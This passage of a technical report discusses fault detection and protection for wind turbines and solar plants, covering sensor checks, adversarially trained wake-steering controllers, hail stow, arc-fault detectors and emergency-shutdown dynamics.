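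### Checking a sensor against physics

A physical model can provide another opinion without another sensor of the same kind. In light wind, for example, the power that the rotor takes from the air should match the power that the generator produces. Liu, Brandetti and Mulders use this balance to check the rotor-speed sensor. Their controller infers the wind speed Û from the measured rotor speed and the generator torque. If the sensor reports α times the real speed, Û is wrong too. Comparing it with a separate measurement of wind speed, U, gives approximately

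α ≈ (Û/U)³

when the rotor is near its best operating point. A sensor that reads 5% low makes the inferred wind speed about 1.7% lower than the measured one. The program adjusts its estimate of α in small steps until the two sides of the full equation agree, then divides the sensor reading by α to correct it. In the simulation, the alarm came six seconds after the fault began.

Because the method cubes the wind speed, it is very sensitive to errors in the wind measurement. If the anemometer reads 1.7% low and the rotor-speed sensor is healthy, the program estimates α at about 1.05. It then divides a correct rotor-speed reading by 1.05, so the controller receives a speed that is 5% too low, the kind of error the method is meant to remove. The researchers assume an accurate wind measurement from a calibration campaign, a perfect turbine model and no other faulty sensors. These conditions are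 hard to meet with a nacelle anemometer in disturbed air, so it is safer to investigate a disagreement between the measurements than to correct a reading automatically.

Some faults are visible in a single signal without any physical model. *Multi-Dimensional Entropy for Vibration Data Quality Control in Wind Turbines*, by engineers at the turbine manufacturer Mingyang, screens vibration recordings before they reach a fault detector. The engineers labelled 57,643 recordings by hand, including bad ones from failed sensors and from turbines that were shutting down. Their program describes each recording with seven numbers, six of which are entropies. It sorts the values into bins and computes

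H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of values in bin i. A frozen signal falls into one bin and has an entropy of 0, while a signal spread evenly over eight bins has an entropy of 3. But the program subtracts each recording's average first, so a constant bias disappears before the check. That is acceptable for vibration, where the average carries little information. The same check on a wind vane would miss the most common fault.

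### The standard test cases

Before 2009, researchers tested their fault detectors on different turbines and different faults. *Fault Tolerant Control of Wind Turbines* (Odgaard, Stoustrup and Kinnaert, 2009) introduced a common benchmark, a simulated 4.8 MW turbine driven by a fixed sequence of measured wind, with faults at set times. The turbine has two sensors for each blade's pitch angle, two for rotor speed and two for generator speed. A faulty sensor either sticks at one reading or develops a gain error. Other faults affect the generator's power converter and the hydraulic pitch system, or change the friction in the drivetrain.

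The benchmark requires a detector to find every fault, and researchers should repeat the simulation 100 times with different measurement noise. After a single sensor fault, the turbine should keep operating without loss of performance, because a healthy duplicate sensor is available. Severe actuator faults, such as a loss of hydraulic pressure, require a fast and safe shutdown. *Optimal and Robust Fault Tolerant Control of Wind Turbines* (2023) also distinguishes faults that require a shutdown from faults that a suitable controller can handle with some loss of performance.

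The benchmark requires false detections to be more than 100,000 samples apart on average. The controller takes 100 samples a second, so this allows about one every 17 minutes, or 86 a day. Each must clear within three samples, or 0.03 seconds. This may be tolerable if a false detection only switches the controller to the duplicate sensor for that long, but not if it stops the turbine.

The benchmark's list of faults doesn't include wind-vane faults. Odgaard and colleagues warn that the wind measurement is noisy and likely to have an offset, but they treat this as a difficulty for the detector, not as a fault it has to find. A good result on the benchmark is therefore no evidence that a detector can find faults in the wind vane, the sensor wake steering depends on most.

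The benchmark led to an international competition, and *A Benchmark Evaluation of Fault Tolerant Wind Turbine Control Concepts*, by Odgaard and Stoustrup, evaluates the three best entries. Later work has added learned controllers and real hardware, as in the pitch experiments above. Supergen ORE Hub's *Using Reinforcement Learning to Mitigate Faults for Offshore Wind Turbines* describes a learned controller that outperformed two conventional methods in simulations with faulty sensors and actuators. It is a short project summary and does not quantify the improvement.

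In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) measure how sensor faults affect the accuracy of learned forecasting models. One of their four tasks uses 96 hours of data from a turbine at the Penmanshiel wind farm to predict its power over the next six hours. They add eight kinds of fault to the inputs, one at a time, and divide the prediction error with the fault by the error without it. Two models were slightly more accurate than a third on clean data, but the third had the lowest error when each model was given the fault that affected it most, so choosing a model by its accuracy on clean data would have led to the wrong choice for a site with unreliable sensors.

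These faults are synthetic, and the researchers say their scores cannot certify safety. The test also has no feedback, because a forecasting error doesn't change the next sensor reading. An error by a yaw controller would change the wake, the power and every later input.

### Errors chosen by a trained adversary

Developers often prepare a learned controller for imperfect sensors by adding random noise to its training data, but random noise may almost never produce the most damaging combinations of errors. Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, searched for these combinations with a second learned program, the adversary, which receives the true measurements and alters the ones that reach the wake-steering controller. The adversary's reward is the negative of the controller's.

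The simulated farm has two turbines in line, seven rotor diameters apart. Every ten seconds, the controller receives each turbine's wind speed, wind direction, yaw offset and power, along with the ten previous values of each, and changes the yaw offsets. The adversary can shift the measurements of wind speed by up to 4 m/s, wind direction by up to 10 degrees, yaw offset by up to 20 degrees and power by up to half a megawatt. It can change each error by only a tenth of its maximum per step, so an error takes at least 100 seconds to reach its maximum.

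The most successful method was an "arms race", in which the researchers trained an adversary against a controller, then a new controller against that adversary, and so on. They compared the best resulting controller with one trained on random noise and constant biases within the same limits. At worst, the noise-trained controller produced 39% less power than ordinary operation without steering, while the arms-race controller produced 7.9% more. Under attack, the noise-trained controller also commanded yaw offsets that the researchers think would probably break a real turbine.

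This is good evidence that random noise can leave dangerous errors untested, but much weaker evidence that the new controller is safe. The 7.9% is the worst result against a handful of adversaries, and a new adversary could produce a worse one. During the arms race, the adversary trained against a given controller usually beat it. The researchers also stress that repeating the training from different random starting points would almost certainly give different results.

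The test covered only winds of 6 to 7 m/s from within a six-degree sector along the row, and the simulation had no turbulence. Turbulence breaks up wakes and makes sensor readings fluctuate, so it could change both the possible gain and the adversary's opportunities. An error of 4 m/s is also very large in a 6 m/s wind, so an ordinary plausibility check might catch it.

Adversarial training also reduced performance with healthy sensors. Controllers from later rounds generally did worse, and one had effectively lost the ability to operate in these conditions. One cause is that each new controller trains only against the latest adversary. When the researchers kept all earlier adversaries and ordinary noise in the training, performance with healthy sensors was better in nearly every round, but it still declined after the eighth. Since a farm's sensors work properly most of the time, an owner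 needs results for both healthy and faulty sensors before accepting such a controller. Windmann and colleagues found that the benefit of adversarial training also depends on the task. One form of it made forecasts less sensitive to faults on turbine data but more sensitive on road-traffic data.

Quick and colleagues also attacked a conventional controller, which uses the PyWake wake model to calculate the best offsets for the measured wind. Several adversaries eliminated nearly all its gain, but according to the researchers, none could make it perform worse than ordinary operation. In their example, the wind comes from the east, along the row, but the corrupted reading is north. In a north wind the turbines would be side by side, with no wake to avoid, so the controller sets both offsets to zero and the turbines face the wind as they would without wake steering.

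This protection exists because the false direction reaches only the PyWake calculation, while the simulator measures each offset from the true average wind direction. Even then, the guarantee seems too strong, because a direction error of a few degrees could make the model steer the wake to the wrong side, which might produce less power than not steering. On a real farm, the same vane may supply the wind direction to both the wake model and the yaw drive. Quick and colleagues acknowledge that if the error also affected the direction from which offsets are measured, the turbines could turn all the way around, though they expect a real controller's safety limits to prevent it.

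## Solar plants: trackers, inverters and electrical faults

A wind turbine can deal with most hazards by turning its blades out of the wind and stopping, but a solar plant has no equivalent emergency action. Its panels produce voltage in daylight even when the inverter is off, and the tracker position that protects them from hail can expose them to wind. Software that protects a solar plant must therefore identify the hazard correctly before choosing a safe state.

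### Why steep panels survive hail

Stow is the tilt to which a tracker moves its panels to survive wind, hail or snow. Hail is the main reason insurers care about it. *VDE Americas upgrades hail risk model for utility-scale solar* (pv magazine, 2026) reports that hail accounts for 6% of loss events at solar plants but 73% of total losses. *How hail is rewriting the solar insurance rulebook* (pv magazine, 2026) reports a lower share, 27% of losses from natural catastrophes and extreme weather worldwide, based on the closed claims of one insurer, AXIS Capital.

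A hailstone does the most damage when it hits the glass squarely. If it falls straight down onto a panel tilted by an angle θ, the share of its energy that goes into the glass is roughly

cos² θ,

or 25% at 60 degrees and 7% at 75 degrees. A steep panel also catches fewer stones. According to AXIS Capital's *Solar vs Hail*, field and laboratory data confirm that a steep stow can significantly reduce broken glass and fine cracks in the cells.

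Wind changes these numbers considerably. Suppose a stone falls at 30 m/s in a 15 m/s wind. If a panel is tilted 60 degrees and faces away from the wind, the stone arrives almost parallel to the glass and delivers less than 1% of the energy it would deliver to a flat panel. If the panel faces into the wind, the figure is 87%. Maugeri (2025), in a presentation for an International Energy Agency programme, therefore recommends tilting panels to their maximum angle, facing away from the wind. However, VDE Americas, a consultancy specialising in hail risk, wrote in pv magazine (2025) that it had not worked out how to predict the wind direction when hail falls, which often differs from the direction of the storm.

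### From forecast to motor

Bostock, Elser and Previtali (2024), in *Best Practices for Hail Stow of Single-Axis Tracker-Mounted Solar Projects*, describe how plants should respond to a hail alert. A weather service sends an electronic alert when it expects hail of at least 25 mm within a set distance of the plant. The plant's SCADA system then commands every row to its stow angle. At plants without this automation, staff at a remote control centre read the alert and send the command themselves. If they have not done so within about two minutes, the site manager should intervene.

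A hailstorm can travel at 97 km/h, so operators may have only half an hour to stow the trackers after it enters a 48 km alert radius. Some trackers need 15 minutes or more to reach the stow angle. If the alert email takes five minutes to arrive and the operator takes ten to act, no time is left to spare. Bostock and colleagues suggest a radius of up to 97 km for some sites and recommend leaving the trackers stowed overnight. They regard on-site hail sensors as a last resort for triggering a stow, because the sensors respond only once hail is hitting the panels.

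Automated hail stow does not require machine learning. In a vendor case study reported in TaiyangNews' *Nextpower Automated Hail Stow Reduces Risk At Utility Solar Projects*, external forecasts triggered stow sequences that engineers had defined in advance. Machine-learning software such as TrueCapture adjusts the same tracker rows in ordinary weather, so the two programs have to share the motors.

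### When hail and wind need different positions

Wind pushes harder on a steeply tilted panel, and the load grows with the square of wind speed. After a typhoon in Guam, NREL, an American national laboratory, listed excessive tilt among the causes of damage to solar arrays and warned that more than 5 degrees could be a risk there. Wind can also set a tracker oscillating at wind speeds well below its design limit, according to a summary on a site of the information company RELX. The summary also describes a plant in Queensland, Australia, that used live weather data to stow its rows in a severe thunderstorm and suffered no damage.

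According to AXIS Capital, some trackers stow for wind at their maximum angle and others lie flat. Trackers that lie flat have no ideal position for a storm with both hail and strong wind. Bostock and colleagues recommend giving hail priority where the manufacturer allows it. They also warn that an automatic wind response could override a hail command. An engineer can find this conflict only by testing both commands together, since each works correctly alone.

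Tilting a row to the opposite side is also risky. A west-facing row must pass through horizontal to face east, and hail that arrives early would hit the panels while they are flat. Bostock and colleagues therefore recommend the nearest maximum tilt as the default, even though the panels may then face into the wind.

### Stuck motors and lost communication

Even when the hail forecast is correct, a storm can cut mains power shortly before the hail arrives and leave mains-powered trackers in their production position. AXIS Capital's guide describes a battery-powered system in which each row stows itself if it loses communication for longer than a set time. The description comes from the tracker's maker, but the principle is sound. The timeout must be shorter than the time the storm takes to arrive, yet long enough that a brief radio fault does not stow the whole plant.

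The clearest comparison of stowed and unstowed panels comes from two storms that crossed Fort Bend County, Texas, on 15 and 16 March 2024. VDE Americas' *VDE featured in kWh Analytics' Solar Risk Assessment 2025* (2025) reports the results from three plants, based on interviews with their operators. All three plants used a stow angle of 52 degrees and panels with 2 mm of glass on each side.

| Plant | Hail size estimated by radar | Position | Hail damage |
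|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 40–50 mm | Stowed | None |
| Site B, under construction | 50–75 mm | Stowed | None |
| Site C, most rows | 75–100 mm | Stowed | None |
| Site C, about 40 modules | 75–100 mm | Not stowed, because of a motor fault | Yes |

Site C provides the best evidence because stowed and unstowed panels at the same site went through the same storm. The operator already knew about the motor fault, so ordinary maintenance could have prevented the damage. *Texas hailstorm damages thousands of solar panels at 350MW farm* (Power Engineering International, 2024) reports that Fighting Jays, a 350 MW plant nearby, lost thousands of panels. One can't tell how much of the difference in damage came from stowing without knowing the angle of that plant's trackers when the hail arrived.

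The Fort Bend results give less assurance that 52 degrees is steep enough. Radar tends to overestimate hail size, the investigators could not establish which way the panels faced relative to the wind, and a tracker maker supported the study. By the cos² rule, a panel at 52 degrees takes about 38% of the energy of a stone that falls straight down, compared with 7% at 75 degrees, so a steeper stow would have left more margin. PV Tech's *Hailstorms, stow methods and fire lead US solar project risks* (2026), which reports on the insurer kWh Analytics' latest assessment, puts a robust stow at 70 degrees or more.

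VDE's *2025 Resilient Power Report* (2025) says that owners still have no established way to prove before a storm that a stow system works reliably. Bostock and colleagues recommend at least two full tests a year. These tests would reveal a stuck motor but would not show whether a storm forecast will arrive in time.

### The price of a needless stow

Stowing reduces output, but storm clouds usually block much of the sunlight anyway. Bostock and colleagues cite an estimate by kWh Analytics that stowing a Texas plant during every severe thunderstorm watch, warning and advisory would reduce its annual revenue by only 0.1%. For a 200 MW plant running at 25% of capacity and selling power at 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is about $17,500 a year. The hailstorm that destroyed the Midway project in Texas in 2019 led to a $70 million insurance claim. With these figures, routine stowing pays for itself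 if it prevents one such loss every 4,000 years.

The same comparison applies to a single alert. If stowing costs c and prevents a loss L with probability p, it is worthwhile when

p > c/L.

Stowing the 200 MW plant for an hour in full sun costs at most $8,000 in lost output, so the plant should stow if the chance of preventing a $70 million loss is greater than 1 in 8,750. Few forecasts can rule out damaging hail that confidently once a severe storm is nearby, so most stows will probably turn out to be unnecessary. The calculation changes if the tracker is vulnerable to wind at a steep tilt, because a needless hail stow could then break the structure.

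A controller trained to maximise production might never learn that stowing panels for hail is worthwhile. Around Fort Bend, hail of at least 45 mm falls once every 25 to 50 years on average, so ten years of local records have a 66% to 82% chance of containing none. In such records, stowing loses energy without ever preventing damage, so a controller trained on them would be rewarded for stowing late and returning to production early. Adding simulated hail losses to the training would help, but a simpler remedy is to give the stow command priority over the learned program, so that the program cannot delay it.

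### The electrical signature of an arc

The direct current from solar panels does not fall to zero many times a second as alternating current does, so an arc has less chance to go out. Series arcs form at loose connectors and broken conductors, and some inverters already use machine learning to detect them. Parallel arcs jump between conductors at different voltages, and ground arcs find a path through the earth. *Arc Fault Detection for Photovoltaic Systems Using Independent Component Analysis Technique* describes series arcs as the hardest to detect because their signal is small.

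Inverters produce electrical noise of their own. Their transistors switch thousands of times a second and create narrow peaks at the switching frequency and its multiples. An arc sounds more like a hiss, with energy spread over a wide range of frequencies. Lu and Ko (2026), in *Protection-Oriented Non-Intrusive Arc Fault Detection in Photovoltaic DC Systems via Rule–AI Fusion*, base their detector on this difference. A small antenna near the cable measures the signal strength P at frequencies from 12 to 80 kilohertz (kHz). For each frequency k, the program computes

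Z(k) = (P(k) − μ(k)) / d(k),

where μ is the recent average and d the typical deviation from it. An inverter peak raises Z at a few frequencies, while an arc raises it across a broad band. A fixed rule declares an arc when enough neighbouring frequencies exceed a threshold. A small neural network examines only the cases that narrowly fail the rule, and it can add an alarm but not cancel one. A badly trained network in this position could cause false trips, but it could not suppress an alarm from the rule.

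The device detected 97% of arcs in tests at a household, a laboratory and a solar site. In most of the misses, the arc did not ignite or did not last. Lu and Ko leave testing on a wider range of inverters to future work. They also acknowledge that if the average μ adapts too quickly, it can absorb the abnormal signal, much as a frequently refitted model can come to treat data from a failing bearing as normal.

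### False trips and the certification test

*Arc-Fault Unwanted Tripping Survey with UL 1699B-Listed Products* (Johnson, Armijo and colleagues, 2015) reports tests of ten detectors and inverters, including prototypes. Every one either tripped without an arc or failed to detect a harmful arc. Some tripped when an inverter started up, others when part of the array was reconnected. Field reports attributed unwanted trips to electrical noise from lifts and car-park lighting, which had passed from the building's wiring through the inverter.

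The tests also showed that a long coil of cable, or the capacitance of a wet array, filters out the high-frequency noise that detectors use to identify arcs. Six of the seven products tested for this were susceptible. One certified commercial inverter detected only a third of the 300-watt arcs used in the standard at the time. These products predate the learned detectors discussed here, but the same filtering would weaken the signal that a neural network receives.

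Standards bodies have since revised the test. Fraunhofer ISE's *Safe PV Systems* (2023) describes the procedure in the international standard IEC 63027, whose basic parameters match those of the revised American standard. An electronic power source imitates the solar array, and a machine pulls two electrodes apart at a set speed to create an arc. The detector must switch off the current within 2.5 seconds and before the arc releases 750 joules. Arcs above 300 watts reach the energy limit first, and a 900-watt arc reaches it in 0.83 seconds. After a trip, the inverter may reconnect automatically up to four times in 24 hours. After that, someone must reset it by hand.

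The detection tests cover only series arcs, according to IEC (2023). For devices with software, the American standard also requires a risk analysis that considers both unwanted trips and failures to trip (Intertek, *UL 1699B, Photovoltaic (PV) DC Arc-Fault Circuit Protection*). Passing these tests is a useful minimum, but it doesn't show how a learned detector performs with every combination of panels, cables and inverter it will meet.

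### A learned detector on unfamiliar equipment

Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight, Transferable, and Self-Adaptive Framework for Intelligent DC Arc-Fault Detection*, measured how large that gap can be. Their detector cuts the current signal into short frames, computes the signal strength at each frequency and passes the result to a neural network small enough to run on a chip inside the inverter. The alarm sounds only when the number of consecutive frames that look like an arc passes a threshold. In the laboratory, precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of arcs detected) were both 99.96%. The detector produced no false trips in 35 kinds of normal operation, and in two example tests it cleared the arc in about 1.36 seconds.

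The detector had learned from a laboratory power source. When the researchers connected it to real rooftop panels, its precision fell to 21%, so about four in five alarms were false. Further training on data from those panels raised precision to 95%. The initial drop is much larger than the laboratory-to-field decline in accuracy cited in the earlier section, although precision and accuracy are different measures. It also raises doubt about certification, because the IEC test uses a simulated array too.

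Adapting the arc-detection model to a different inverter required less new data than training from scratch. The original inverter switched at 40 kHz and the second at 25 kHz, which changed the background noise. Performance on the second inverter levelled off once the training included 0.5% to 1% of its labelled data, or about 1,100 to 2,200 samples. Someone still has to create arcs on each new inverter to obtain these samples.

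The laboratory scores are probably somewhat inflated, because the team split its data at random and very similar frames may have appeared in both the training and test sets. Nearly all the researchers work for EcoFlow, which developed the system, and the paper is a preprint.

The method for updating detectors in the field has a more serious weakness. A device uploads data when it raises an alarm, and alarms that experts, users or a rule-based checker confirm as false become new training data. A missed arc raises no alarm, so it never becomes training data. Before a wider release, the company tries each new model on a few devices and monitors their alarms and false trips. A model that had only become less sensitive would produce fewer of both and appear to be an improvement. To detect this, the developer would have to test every new version on recorded arcs, including arcs from the kind of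 site that prompted the update. A faulty update sent to the whole fleet could also trip many inverters together, as the next section discusses.

### Faults in inverter data and thermal images

Arc detectors respond once an arc has formed. Predictive maintenance aims to find the loose connector before it arcs, and the inverter is the cheapest source of data for this. A normal-behaviour model can learn how much current each string should produce in a given amount of sunlight and flag any string that produces less than its neighbours.

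This catches a dead string easily, but lost power is a poor measure of fire risk. Take a corroded connector with a resistance of 1 ohm in a string that carries 10 amperes at 1,000 volts. The heat it produces is

I²R = 10² × 1 = 100 watts,

concentrated in a small piece of plastic and metal. The string loses only 1% of its power, which a little dust could explain. Johnson and colleagues consider arcs of 100 to 200 watts capable of starting a fire. A model that detects every 5% power loss could therefore miss the connectors most in need of replacement.

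Thermal cameras can locate heat directly. Corley, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Aerial Infrared Health Monitoring of Solar Photovoltaic Farms at Scale*, collected images of 6,155 North American solar sites, mostly from small aircraft. Their program first finds the panels, then looks for hot spots, failed diodes, dead panels or strings, and panels misaligned by a faulty tracker. On test sites away from the training sites, up to 89.8% of the detected faults were real. This is good evidence that the method works on new sites, and stronger evidence than the accuracy figures from earlier studies, which often used images from only a few plants.

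However, the results table doesn't include recall, so it doesn't show how many faults the program missed. The researchers work for Zeitview, the inspection company that built the system. They report that warm soil and shading can still look like panel defects. An aerial survey also records the plant's condition only at the time of the flight, so it can't detect a connector that fails a week later.

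Faults differ in urgency. A dead string mainly loses revenue, while a cell much hotter than its neighbours can ignite nearby material. Corley and colleagues rate a difference of 15°C or more as critical. A misaligned row seems minor on a thermal image, but if its motor has failed, the row will not stow when hail comes.

PV Tech, citing loss data from kWh Analytics, reports that inverters cause 44% of fires at solar plants and 80% of brush fires started by equipment. Aerial imaging of panels and arc detection in their circuits provide little protection against parts overheating inside an inverter cabinet. Temperature sensors and smoke detectors in the cabinet would address that risk more directly.

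### What switching off makes safe

Stopping the inverter interrupts the current through a string, which extinguishes a series arc. It may not extinguish a parallel arc, because the panels can keep feeding current through the fault after the inverter disconnects. The voltage between the cables may also rise, since unloaded panels produce their highest voltage.

Brooks and Rogers argue that an open disconnect switch can give emergency crews a false sense of security. The panels typically keep one side at 300 volts or more during the day. Capacitors in the inverter, or parallel circuits from other panels, can keep the other side live too.

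American rules now require rapid shutdown for solar arrays on buildings. According to Fluke's *Lockout / tagout for solar power systems*, the voltage within the array must fall to 80 volts or less within 30 seconds. Mike Holt Enterprises says the rule exempts some ground-mounted plants' conductors in buildings that house only solar equipment. A technician at a large solar farm therefore can't assume that an emergency button has lowered the voltage.

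| Action | What it does | What may remain dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the inverter | Stops its output and extinguishes a series arc | Panels, cables, inverter capacitors, parallel arcs |
| Open the main AC breaker | Cuts the building's AC supply | Cables between the panels and the inverter |
| Open a DC disconnect | Separates that circuit from the inverter | Both sides of the switch |
| Trigger rapid shutdown | Lowers the voltage within the array | Individual panels, and any circuit where the device has failed |
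| Cover panels with dark, heavy tarps | Reduces their power to near zero | Uncovered panels, and wet tarps touching live parts |

Fire-damaged wiring creates further hazards for firefighters. In *Firefighter Safety and Photovoltaic Installations Research Project*, Backstrom and Dini (2011) describe experiments at the American testing company Underwriters Laboratories. They found that damage could create new current paths through panel frames, metal roofs and gutters, and that some damaged arrays could deliver a fatal shock. Under light from a fire engine or the fire itself, panels produced enough power to lock a person's muscles onto a live part. With a 1,000-volt source, a distance of 20 feet (about 6 metres) kept the current through a hose stream below the limit they considered safe. The experiments predate rapid shutdown, but the report's advice to treat illuminated panels as live still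 applies.

A technician repairing a tracker needs protection from movement as well as voltage. An automatic hail stow can move a row at any time, so the technician has to lock the row's motor before starting work. The locked row will not stow if a storm approaches, but Bostock and colleagues put staff safety ahead of protecting the panels.

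## Protection systems, safe states and loss of communication

If a technician leaves a solar tracker row locked, some panels may be damaged. A lock left in place after maintenance on a wind turbine can disable the main brake, because a modern turbine stops mainly by turning its blades out of the wind. The protection system has to apply that brake in time, whether or not the ordinary controller is working properly.

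### Control and protection

IEC 61400-1, the international design standard for wind turbines, distinguishes control functions, which run the turbine within its normal limits, from protection functions, which act when control has failed or something dangerous has happened. *Safe Operation and Emergency Shutdown of Wind Turbines* (Pedersen and Steiniche, 2012), a master's thesis from Aalborg University, quotes an older edition of the standard, under which the protection functions "shall maintain the wind turbine in a safe condition". Designers must set the levels at which these functions activate so that the turbine stays within its design limits.

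The separation starts with the sensors. In the thesis, the protection system uses "safe life" sensors, which are so reliable that designers may assume they always work, while the controller uses general-purpose ones. If both used the same rotor-speed sensor, a 5% error could delay an overspeed trip until the rotor reached 116% of rated speed, as calculated earlier.

The protection system also has priority over the controller and can bypass it to start a shutdown at any moment, without first diagnosing the fault.

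The pitch drives must work without the grid, since a grid failure is one of the main reasons for needing them. Each blade therefore has its own energy store, either a battery or a tank of pressurised hydraulic fluid. Manufacturers usually make the circuit fail-safe, meaning that losing the signal or the supply turns the blades out of the wind.

The edition that Pedersen and Steiniche cite forbids automatic or remote restart after an emergency shutdown and requires someone to examine the turbine before it restarts. This prevents a controller, or a person in a distant control room, from restarting a damaged machine, but every false alarm leads to a site visit as well as lost output.

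Certifying only the protection system is not enough. Pedersen and Steiniche argue that if this system keeps the turbine safe whatever the controller does, nothing else needs certification and owners can change the control algorithm cheaply. That would suit developers of learned controllers, but the thesis itself leaves fatigue outside the protection system's task. A controller that loads the blades 30% more heavily every day could therefore wear them out without ever triggering a shutdown. A poor controller would also trigger more emergency stops, each of which stresses the machine.

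According to Windtech International, earlier editions of the standard treated control and protection as essentially separate systems, and Edition 4 added the option of a safety-oriented programmed control system that combines them. IEC's *Wind energy generation systems* (2025) is the current consolidated version, Edition 4.1. When control and protection run on separate hardware, an assessor can see much of their independence in the wiring diagram. A combined system can save hardware, but the assessor then has to establish from the software design that a fault in the ordinary control program cannot spread to the protection program.

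DNV-ST-0438 (DNV, 2016, amended 2021) sets minimum requirements for control and protection. The standard applies to onshore and offshore turbines submitted for certification by DNV, a Norwegian certification company.

### An emergency stop, step by step

Suppose a turbine is running at full power when a grid fault removes the load from its generator. An emergency stop then proceeds roughly as follows:

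1. The generator stops resisting the wind's torque, and the rotor speeds up.
2. The protection system detects the fault or the excess speed and opens the safety chain, a circuit that links the emergency buttons and protective switches. Current normally flows through this circuit, so a cut wire also stops the turbine.
3. The pitch drives stop following the controller and use their stored energy to turn the blades toward 90 degrees.
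4. The wind's torque on the rotor falls to zero and then reverses, which slows the rotor.
5. A mechanical brake holds the rotor once it is turning slowly.
6. The turbine stays stopped until a technician has examined and reset it.

Pedersen and Steiniche model the third step as a fixed movement at 8 degrees per second, with no feedback from other measurements. This simple procedure has few ways to fail, which matters more here than a smooth stop.

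On a large turbine, the pitch drives have to back one another up because the mechanical brake cannot replace them. Siemens Gamesa's manual for its SG 6.0-155 turbine, *PERDOC_GERMANY_Safety Concept* (2018), describes the brake as a way to park the turbine for service work or after an emergency stop. The generator must be below a set speed before the brake engages. Pedersen and Steiniche simulated a stop that used the brake together with the blades. The rotor slowed without apparent trouble, but the brake twisted the drive shaft and bent the blades in the direction of rotation.

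### How much time the rotor allows

The NREL 5 MW reference turbine, a published design that many researchers use for simulations, has detailed enough data to calculate how fast all this must happen. With no generator torque, the rotor accelerates at

dω/dt = T/J, with J = Jᵣ + N²J₉,

where T is the wind's torque on the rotor, Jᵣ the rotor's inertia, J₉ the generator's inertia and N the gearbox ratio. The generator turns N times as fast as the rotor, so its inertia counts N² times.

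In reply to Ali, in *Learizing Baseline 5MW Wind Turbine with FAST*, a thread on NREL's user forum, the simulator's developers give a rotor inertia of 38,759,228 kg·m². Their answer to Kaiyu.Fang, in *Drivetrain Properties of 5MW wind turbine(test18)*, gives practically the same figure and confirms 534.116 kg·m² for the generator. With a gearbox ratio of 97,

J = 38.76 million + 97² × 534.116 = 43.78 million kg·m².

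NREL's definition of the turbine lists a rated generator torque of about 43,094 newton-metres, equivalent to 4.18 million newton-metres at the rotor. At the rated rotor speed of 1.267 radians per second (12.1 revolutions a minute), this torque gives 5.3 MW of mechanical power, which is consistent with an electrical output of 5 MW after generator losses.

The rotor therefore accelerates at 4.18/43.78 = 0.0955 radians per second each second, or 7.5% of its rated speed each second. If the wind's torque and the blade pitch stay constant, it speeds up by 10% of rated speed in 1.33 seconds. Laurijsse and colleagues assume a structural limit of 1.6 radians per second for this turbine, 26% above rated speed, which the rotor would reach in about 3.5 seconds.

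The blades do not have to complete their eleven-second turn in that time. Even a small change of angle reduces the wind's torque considerably. As an illustration, assume that the torque falls steadily to zero over the first 10 degrees, which takes 1.25 seconds. The rotor then gains only half as much speed in that period as it would at full torque. If d is the delay in seconds before the blades start to move, the total gain is

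7.5% × (d + 0.625).

| Delay before the blades move | Peak speed if losing the generator triggers the stop | Peak speed if the stop waits for 110% of rated speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 106% | 116% |
| 0.5 seconds | 108% | 118% |
| 1 second | 112% | 122% |
| 2 seconds | 120% | 130% |

With a 2-second delay, a stop triggered at 110% speed lets the rotor exceed the 126% limit, while a stop triggered by the loss of the generator keeps it below. A rising gust would leave less time in both cases. The wake-steering controllers described earlier act every ten seconds, which is too slow to intervene.

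### When the shutdown itself does damage

An emergency stop protects the rotor from overspeed but puts a heavy load on the rest of the turbine. Pedersen and Steiniche simulated one in a steady wind of 23 m/s. Before the stop, the wind held the top of the tower about 0.2 metres back from its resting position. As the blades turned to stop the rotor, the force on the rotor reversed and pulled the tower forward. The tower top swung with a peak displacement of about 0.4 metres, and the blade tips bent forward by almost 4 metres.

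They found no way to avoid this entirely, because on this turbine the blade angles that slow the rotor also pull it forward. A gentler sequence of blade angles could limit the pull, but it would also reduce the braking, and after a generator failure there may not be time for a slower stop.

IEC (2025) lists the emergency stop as a load case separate from faults and grid loss during production, so designers have to calculate the loads that the stop itself causes.

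The timing of the stop matters too. In another simulation, the wind suddenly rose and pushed the tower back toward an assumed displacement limit of 0.7 metres. The protection system started a shutdown when the tower reached the limit, but the tower was still moving and went past it. A supervisor that measures only displacement cannot distinguish movement toward the limit from movement away from it.

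A rough calculation gives an idea of the size of this effect. If the tower swings freely, a displacement x and a speed v lead to a maximum displacement of

√(x² + (v/Ω)²),

where Ω measures how fast the tower sways. The stiffness and inertia that Laurijsse and colleagues use give a value of about 2 radians per second. A tower top that is 0.6 metres back and still moving away at 0.9 m/s will then reach 0.75 metres, or slightly less with damping. Its displacement is within the limit when the stop begins, but it passes the limit about 0.14 seconds later.

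Lowering the trigger to 0.5 metres would catch this case, but it would also stop the turbine in many harmless gusts and would still miss a tower that passes through its resting position at high speed. In the Aalborg work, the turbine therefore begins to shut down when it reaches the edge of a safety envelope, the set of conditions from which a shutdown does no damage.

Laurijsse and colleagues define the envelope with a function B(x), where x contains the rotor speed, the blade angle, and the position and speed of the tower and blades. They look for a function that satisfies three conditions:

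- B(x) ≤ 0 in every normal operating condition.
- B(x) > 0 in every condition that breaks a physical limit.
- B(x) never increases during a shutdown, whatever the wind does within a stated range.

If a shutdown starts while B is zero or less, the third condition keeps B from rising above zero, and the second then ensures that no limit is exceeded. The supervisor only has to calculate B continuously and start the shutdown when B reaches zero. Finding a suitable function takes a lot of computing, but engineers do that in advance, and evaluating the function on the turbine is quick.

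The researchers tested the resulting supervisor in three simulated cases. It let the turbine run in normal operation, stopped it when the generator lost its load, and stopped it when a failed controller turned one blade the wrong way. They describe these tests as very basic verification. The example covers only winds from 17 to 20.5 m/s and assumes that the emergency pitch system works. Small changes to the problem sometimes prevented the software from finding a solution.

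The guarantee also depends on the model's accuracy. If the real tower is more flexible than the simulated one, the real envelope is smaller than calculated. Measuring six quantities instead of one adds sensors that can fail. A practical arrangement would probably keep the simple overspeed trip and add the envelope as a second shutdown criterion.

A learned controller could increase the need for this kind of supervisor. If training rewards it for using every permitted margin, it may often hold the turbine in combinations of speed, load and movement that an ordinary controller rarely produces. Each measurement could look acceptable on its own even though the turbine could no longer stop safely.

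### A collapse in Oregon

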